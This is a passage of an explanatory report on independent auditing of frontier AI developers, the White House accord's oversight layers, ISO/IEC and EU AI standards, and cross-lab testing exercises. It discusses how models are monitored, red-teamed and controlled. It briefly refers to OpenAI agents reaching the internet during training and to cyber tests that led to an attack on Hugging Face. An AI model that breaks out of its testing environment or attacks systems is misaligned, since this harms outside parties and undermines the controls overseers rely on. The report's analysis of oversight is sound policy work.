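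This is close to the lower end of AAL-1 in access and time. It is also mostly testing rather than auditing. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors gave comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Outside evaluators can have money, access or friendships to lose if they criticise a company. METR limits its financial dependence by relying on donations, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A commercial auditor would normally take a fee from the company it audits. At least one company told the Future of Life Institute that its payments to evaluators do not depend on their conclusions. That helps, but an auditor may still soften a report to win next year's contract.

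Brundage and colleagues want auditing firms to avoid depending heavily on any one client. In other industries, a common benchmark for one client's share is 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. Frontier AI has so few companies that auditors would find this hard to meet. An auditor that worked only for six developers, each paying the same, would get about 17% of its income from each. A firm with other customers could stay under the limit, but it might also sell consulting to the developer, which Brundage and colleagues want kept strictly separate from auditing. At AAL-3, they would require the money to come from someone other than the company under audit.

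Developers usually choose their own evaluators, which gives them power even over evaluators that take no fee. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it depends on good working relationships with companies and that this affected the project's design. For example, it let companies withdraw silently, so readers can't tell whether a company missing from the report was never involved or left partway through.

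In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants METR. Anthropic's power to withdraw that authority is the strongest objection, because disclosure can't fix it. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic count against the objection about ties, though they can't show what a more distant reviewer would have found.

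Anthropic now gives outside reviewers more freedom to publish. It could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that since October 2026 the company has given six METR employees equipment and workspace in its offices, and that it can no longer veto their conclusions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

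Anthropic can still require redactions, and it used this power heavily in November. METR was free to state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is a real concern for anyone worried about a race. METR could disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, but readers can't check its reasoning.

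Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish results from pre-release tests, and the company has the final say on what goes into its system cards. Google DeepMind writes its own summary of what testers found. Readers of these documents can't easily tell whether the developer left out an unwelcome result.

Someone outside the company should still be able to see the full evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose giving unredacted audit reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also receive the reports and could inspect the audit itself. Under METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may see the most sensitive details about unreleased models. This protects the company's secrets, but few of their colleagues can then check the work.

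Auditors also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this. One, Tomek Korbak, reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job.

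Outsiders can't determine which account is right. Either way, employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions unless they know exactly what they may share. A written agreement between the company and the evaluator could specify this for staff. California's SB 53 doesn't protect staff who talk to evaluators.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

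1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training as well as in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the auditors' reports.

The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Because the controls apply during training, an auditor could examine the stage at which OpenAI's agents first reached the internet.

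The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with the White House, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review its compliance.

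The auditors may therefore start a month before the standards for their audits exist. The board committees will also meet too early to learn much from the auditors. An auditor hired on 31 December would have at most a month before those meetings, enough for a quick AAL-1 audit but not for AAL-2. The auditors have no deadline.

The auditors' task is also unclear. Under the accord, they are to assess whether the controls work, which is an auditor's job. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". A company could claim to have done that by paying a firm to test its models, without letting the firm see how the company makes decisions.

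The published commitments also leave open what access the auditors will get, who will pay them, whether they can publish their findings and what happens if they find the controls don't work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter requirements, but Brundage and colleagues raise the same problem. They propose a body modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

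Financial auditors have long struggled with a public that expects audits to rule out fraud, which is much more than auditors usually promise. External auditors of AI companies could face the same problem. Unless each company publishes its audit's scope and level of assurance, readers may not know whether "externally audited" means three weeks of tests on a single model or months of work inside the company.

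## International standards for testing and managing AI

If auditors judge each AI developer against its own policy, readers can't compare favourable reports on different developers. International standards could give auditors a common set of rules. Most international AI standards come from SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). By December 2026, published standards covered managing AI, assessing its effects and testing it, but none limited how dangerous a model could be at release.

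### From proposal to published standard

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. Companies, academics and officials usually take part through them. Each project goes through numbered stages, which ISO shows on the project's page. National bodies vote on a proposal at stage 10, and if it succeeds, a working group writes a draft at stage 20. The committee reviews the draft at stage 30. National bodies then comment and vote on a fuller version at stage 40, called the enquiry. Approval and publication follow at stages 50 and 60.

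An international AI standard can take more than two years to develop. ISO/IEC 42007, a draft on checking AI systems against standards, was still awaiting approval and publication 28 months after its first vote. Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI 42007* dates that vote to 2 July 2024 and the start of the project to 14 November that year. The committee began voting on its draft on 20 November 2025, according to *ISO/IEC CD 42007*, a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). Public comments on the next version closed on 3 November 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026).

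Much of this time is spent finding wording that rival countries and companies can all accept. According to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release from two Singaporean agencies, over 250 experts from more than 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China, were expected at SC 42's April meeting. Where methods are still developing, the committee can publish a Technical Specification (TS), which has a simpler approval process than a full International Standard.

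### What a certificate attests

Suppose a factory makes bicycle helmets. A management standard covers how the factory runs itself, for example whether it records complaints and puts someone in charge of fixing faults. A test-method standard covers how to measure a helmet, including the height of the drop and the shape of the surface it lands on. A product standard with a pass mark sets the hardest blow that may reach the wearer's head in that test. Without the pass mark, a well-run factory could measure its helmets correctly, find them weak and still sell them.

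A conformity assessment checks whether a product or organisation meets the requirements of a written standard. It can also cover data, designs, claims and people, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*. In certification, an outside body does the check and issues a certificate, whose meaning depends entirely on the standard used.

The main certifiable standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, is a management standard. A companion, 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers. Genorma's *ISO/IEC DIS 42006* describes them as auditing the management system of an organisation that develops or uses AI. A 42001 certificate therefore means the auditors found that this system met the requirements within a stated scope. The auditors don't have to test the organisation's models. M's developer could find that M is good at cyberattacks, record the risk, have the right manager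 accept it, and keep its certificate.

This is narrower than the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, which would also verify what a company claims about its models.

### The documents that bear on a release

| Document | Kind | Scope | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management standard | How an organisation sets policy, assesses and treats AI risks, and improves | Published in 2023 |
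| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance | How to assess an AI system's effects on people and society | Published in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Test-method specification | How to apply existing software-testing standards to AI | Published in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Test-method specification | Benchmarking and red-teaming of generative AI that takes and produces text | In development; a working group had a draft by mid-2026 |
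| ISO/IEC 42007 | Guidance | How to design certification and other assessment schemes for AI systems | Draft; comments closed on 3 November |
| INCITS 594-202x | American risk-management framework | Risks unique to the most advanced general-purpose AI | In development; call for participants in June |

The testing documents come closest to what a developer does before release. In the final draft of TS 42119-2, which ISO (2025) put to an eight-week vote that summer, testers start from a system's risks and choose techniques to match. This approach suits a medical classifier with a defined job better than it suits M, whose users will give it tasks that the developer never considered.

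TS 42119-8 is meant to fill that gap. Voting on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, and Singapore presented it publicly in April 2026. The press release calls it an international standard, but ISO lists it as a Technical Specification. According to BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, it will cover how to run assessments and how to interpret and document the results, but will leave out "specific quantitative technical details", such as a minimum number of prompts.

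Its red-teaming covers only attacks through prompts, not tampering with training data or other technical attacks on a model. On a plain reading, it also excludes tests like ExploitGym, where agents use tools to act on other software, so the testing method that failed most seriously in 2026 would still have no standard of its own.

Another proposal, ISO/IEC 26200, would cover the evaluation and ethical use of language models. The scope in ISS's *ISO/IEC NP 26200* excludes "proprietary language models", which would rule out Claude, GPT and Gemini. Voting on whether to start the project closed on 9 December 2025.

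42007 is for people who design certification schemes. *International Standards on AI*, a list from OIML, the international body for legal measurement, urges governments to comment on 42007 because it concerns how such schemes should work. A government or industry group could use 42007 to build a scheme for models like M, but would have to supply the requirements itself.

The American project is the only one of the six aimed specifically at frontier AI. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to join. ANSI, which oversees American standards, accredits INCITS, the committee in charge. The planned framework would cover the whole process of managing risk. The announcement mentions cyber and biological threats but no limit on either.

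SC 42 also has a preliminary item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. A preliminary item comes before the vote on a proposal. James Gealy of SaferAI, a French non-profit, leads the item and also edits 42119-8, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026).

### Why none of them sets a limit

None of the published documents sets a limit that a very capable model must meet, and neither do the announced scopes of the drafts. 42001 requires an organisation to decide for itself which risks it will accept, and 42005 advises organisations to set their own thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. If M's developer decided to accept a 5% yearly chance of contributing to a major cyberattack, neither document would rule that out.

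Other industries do have limits. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led comparison of company frameworks with risk-management standards, cites an example from aviation. Failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flying by a single aircraft.

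Suppose a standard allowed a model one catastrophic failure per billion uses. This limit isn't especially strict, since a model used ten million times a day would reach a billion uses in 100 days. But by the 3/n rule, the developer would need three billion independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the model met the standard.

Aircraft makers combine the known failure rates of a plane's parts rather than fly three billion hours before selling it. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. M has no separate parts with known failure rates, and its safeguards may share a cause of failure. Ziosi and colleagues note that researchers have done little to explore how methods for analyzing combinations of failures, such as fault tree analysis, apply to frontier AI.

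A committee could instead set a limit on ability. It might require that no developer offer the public unrestricted access to a model that can, on its own, attack a well-defended network. Developers' own thresholds already work roughly like this, though a model's failure on a test proves less about its abilities than a success does.

### A developer's gates and the standards

The table lists the stages of M's review alongside the ISO/IEC documents. Items beginning with "A" are controls from an annex to ISO/IEC 42001. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies doing so.

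| Stage | What the ISO/IEC documents require or advise | What developers' frameworks contain |
|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | Criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks (42001, clause 6.1.1) | Named dangerous abilities, usually without a probability of harm |
| Capability and behaviour tests | Documented ways of testing, with criteria for using them (42001, A.6.2.4); a test record (TS 42119-2, clause 5.6) | Dangers to test for, triggers for deeper tests, and elicitation |
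| Adding safeguards | A plan for treating each risk (42001, clause 6.1.3) | Filters, access limits and protection of the model's weights |
| Ethical review | An assessment of effects on individuals, groups and societies (42001, clause 6.1.4; 42005) | Usually nothing |
| Internal deployment | No separate gate, though 42001 covers AI that an organisation uses itself | Approval or disclosure for some models and uses |
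| Release | Designated managers accept the remaining risk (42001, clause 6.1.3); the system meets stated requirements first (A.6.2.5) | Named decision-makers at Anthropic and OpenAI, but not at Google |
| After release | Monitoring, internal audit and management review (42001, clause 9) | New assessments after large gains in ability; some incident reporting |

Most of the extra work for M's developer would be in the impact assessment. For the companion product, the developer would have to consider the effects on lonely teenagers even if M had crossed no capability threshold. The developer could still decide to sell the product.

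The standards also call for more explanation of risk than AI developers' frameworks provide. Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with general and AI-specific risk standards, a guide to safety in standards and a medical-device standard, but left out ISO/IEC 42001. Under the standards, an organisation estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, then compares the estimate with its criteria. The frameworks mostly use test scores to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which determines the safeguards, without stating how likely harm is.

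This means a developer could assign M to the High tier directly from the 15-point gain in the biology trial, without estimating how many people might try to make a weapon, how many would succeed because of M, or how much the filters would reduce that number. Any such estimate would be rough, but outsiders could use it to see which assumption the decision depended on and dispute it.

The standards are also stricter on some details. ISO 14971, for medical devices, lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating how the differences could affect the chance of a hazardous situation. Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear whether AI companies do this when they rely on results from a comparable model. Anthropic's comparison of two snapshots' scores on automated tests goes some way toward this, but a maker of heart pumps would also have to explain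 what each change to the pump might do.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety, also ranks protective measures. A designer should first remove the hazard, then add guards, and only then rely on warnings to users. Misuse filters and access limits are guards. Removing the hazard might mean keeping dangerous biology out of M's training data, which could also make M less useful to honest biologists.

The standards make top management accountable for risk, assign oversight to a separate body, and require enough staff and money for the work. Most of the five frameworks covered resources only vaguely or not at all.

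The companies' frameworks are more specific than the general standards on nearly everything particular to frontier AI. They list weapons and cyberattacks as risks, whereas the general standards describe how to look for risks without specifying any. Some companies run light tests first and deeper ones if the scores are high, a method that Ziosi and colleagues rarely found in the general standards. Some also give a model extra tools during testing, bring in outside testers or report serious incidents. Meta's framework linked thresholds to the decision to "stop development".

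The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that conventional risk management may be inadequate for some of these risks, partly because companies must prepare for abilities that don't exist yet. That is a good reason to add to the general standards, but it doesn't explain why a framework should leave out the likelihood of the harms it already names.

Ziosi and colleagues conclude that future standards should combine the two approaches. Some of them, including Gealy, write standards, so they had reason to favour this conclusion. They compared documents rather than companies' conduct, and acknowledge that a company may follow practices internally that its framework doesn't mention. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework.

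### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

ISO/IEC standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a regulator requires them. In the EU, if a company follows a European standard that the Commission has formally recognised, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to show that it meets those requirements.

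artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* sets out the route. The Commission requests a standard, and the European standards bodies draft it, consult on it, vote and publish. The Commission then checks the text against the law. The presumption begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A 42001 certificate therefore doesn't give a company this presumption, however thorough the audit was.

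The first AI standard to complete the route was EN 18286, another management standard. It covers quality management for providers of AI systems and supports the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the two European standards bodies responsible, calls it a fundamental step towards compliance. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. A company that built M into high-risk software could use EN 18286, but M's developer could not use it to show that M itself met the separate rules for general-purpose models.

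The Act allows the Commission to request standards covering the duties of those models' providers (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). But Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission had delayed this work to try the Code of Practice first, and that the delay could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. Until then, a developer that doesn't sign the Code has no recognised standard to use instead.

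The high-risk standards have also been delayed. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as one reason complying with the Act had become more burdensome than expected.

To catch up, the standards bodies shortened their approval process. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that succeeds at the enquiry stage can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A valid objection raised during the enquiry may therefore not change the first version that companies have to follow.

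California's SB 53 gives standards much less force. A large developer's published framework must describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law names no standard and creates no presumption of compliance. M's developer could probably comply by writing that it had reviewed 42001 and found it too general for frontier risks. But if it promised to follow 42001 and then failed to, the state's Attorney General could seek a penalty.

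### How far laboratories agree

A testing standard is meant to let two laboratories get the same result when they test the same model. National AI institutes have tried to get matching results in three published joint exercises, through a network that now has ten members, including the EU.

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that American, British and Singaporean teams tested one open model, Llama 3.1 405B, in the network's first testing exercise in November 2024. They used public benchmarks on which the model already scored well, because they wanted to study the testing rather than the model.

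| Benchmark | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first results | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School mathematics, after joint debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (score out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

In mathematics, the teams found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer in different ways. Correcting this cut Singapore's apparent error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%, with no change to the model. If a standard had set a pass mark of 95%, the model would at first have passed only in the United States. After the correction, it would also have passed in Singapore but still narrowly failed in Britain.

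The gap in reading comprehension had a different cause. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent more time improving its instructions, while the other teams used simple instructions. None of the teams made a mistake, but they gave the model different amounts of help, and a reader who saw only one score wouldn't know how much it had received.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

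The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports much less settled results. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two AI judges disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages the judges were more lenient than the annotators. Suppose M behaves unsafely in 40% of runs, and a judge misses half of those and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The judge would disagree with human annotators 23% of the time (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05), and the measured unsafe rate would be 23% instead of 40%.

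In the cybersecurity part, some of the testers' choices hardly mattered for the two models tested. For example, doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes. But increasing the randomness of the output made one model perform worse and barely changed the other. The models also ran into faults in the test machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have made the models look weaker than they were.

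These exercises show that laboratories can agree on simple tests if they share their code and transcripts. They are weaker evidence on whether an independent laboratory would reach the same result without that help. The division of work also limited how much the institutes could check one another. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the network's only African member, moved from annotating results to designing tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model.

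### What is ready to standardise

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has since put some of these lessons into a guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide advises evaluators to define in advance what they want to measure, check automated graders against human judgement, and record every change they make to a test. A decision to release M would depend mostly on work the guide doesn't cover, which includes red-teaming, tests of agents, tests of how models tend to behave, trials of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results.

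The guide also addresses the main difficulty in making tests comparable. Every model should be scored the same way, but prompts can differ if the aim is to find out the most a model can do. A standard prompt makes scores easier to compare, but it may hide a newer model's ability because it happened to suit an older one. In a safety review, underestimating a model is worse than having scores that are harder to compare. An international standard could avoid this by fixing the scoring but not the prompts, and requiring testers to report how much effort they put into elicitation.

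Fixed tasks also go out of date. The joint exercise of July 2025 used Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and Mythos Preview got a perfect score on it the following April. A standard requiring Cybench would have become useless for the strongest models before most committees could have finished writing it. ISO reviews its standards only every five years, while Anthropic revised its scaling policy several times in 2026 alone. Slowness has one advantage, since a company would find it much harder to get a committee of 35 countries to relax a standard just before a release than to relax its own, as Anthropic did before Opus 4.

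TS 42119-8 avoids going out of date by leaving out numbers, but this weakens the comparability that Singapore promises. Two developers could follow it, one with 300 prompts and the other with 30,000. If neither saw a failure, the results would be consistent with failure rates of up to 1% and 0.01% respectively, yet both could say they had used the international method. A requirement for each developer to publish the number of trials and the resulting bound would solve much of this problem, and would not need updating for each new model.

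Some critics worry that standards replace outcomes with process. They are right about ISO/IEC 42001, since a developer can hold the certificate and still release a dangerous model. Process requirements still matter when the failure is in the process. OpenAI resumed the cyber tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, apparently without involving the people who best understood the agents' behaviour. A pass mark for the finished model would not have prevented that, but a requirement to show all known incidents to the person approving a restart might have.

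Methods for judging agents and whole systems are less ready to be standardised. UK AISI reports that evaluators have not yet agreed on best practice for testing AI systems rather than models alone. If a committee adopted today's AI judges as the accepted method, developers could cite the standard to defend results that human annotators would reject in a quarter of cases.

Whoever writes a standard gains some influence over what counts as a good result. MLCommons, which makes benchmarks, is contributing to 42119-8, including the part on what makes a benchmark useful. Its expertise is valuable, but it has an obvious interest in how that part is written. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about how open the drafting of AI standards was and who took part. The Ombudswoman asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the process more transparent,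 according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).
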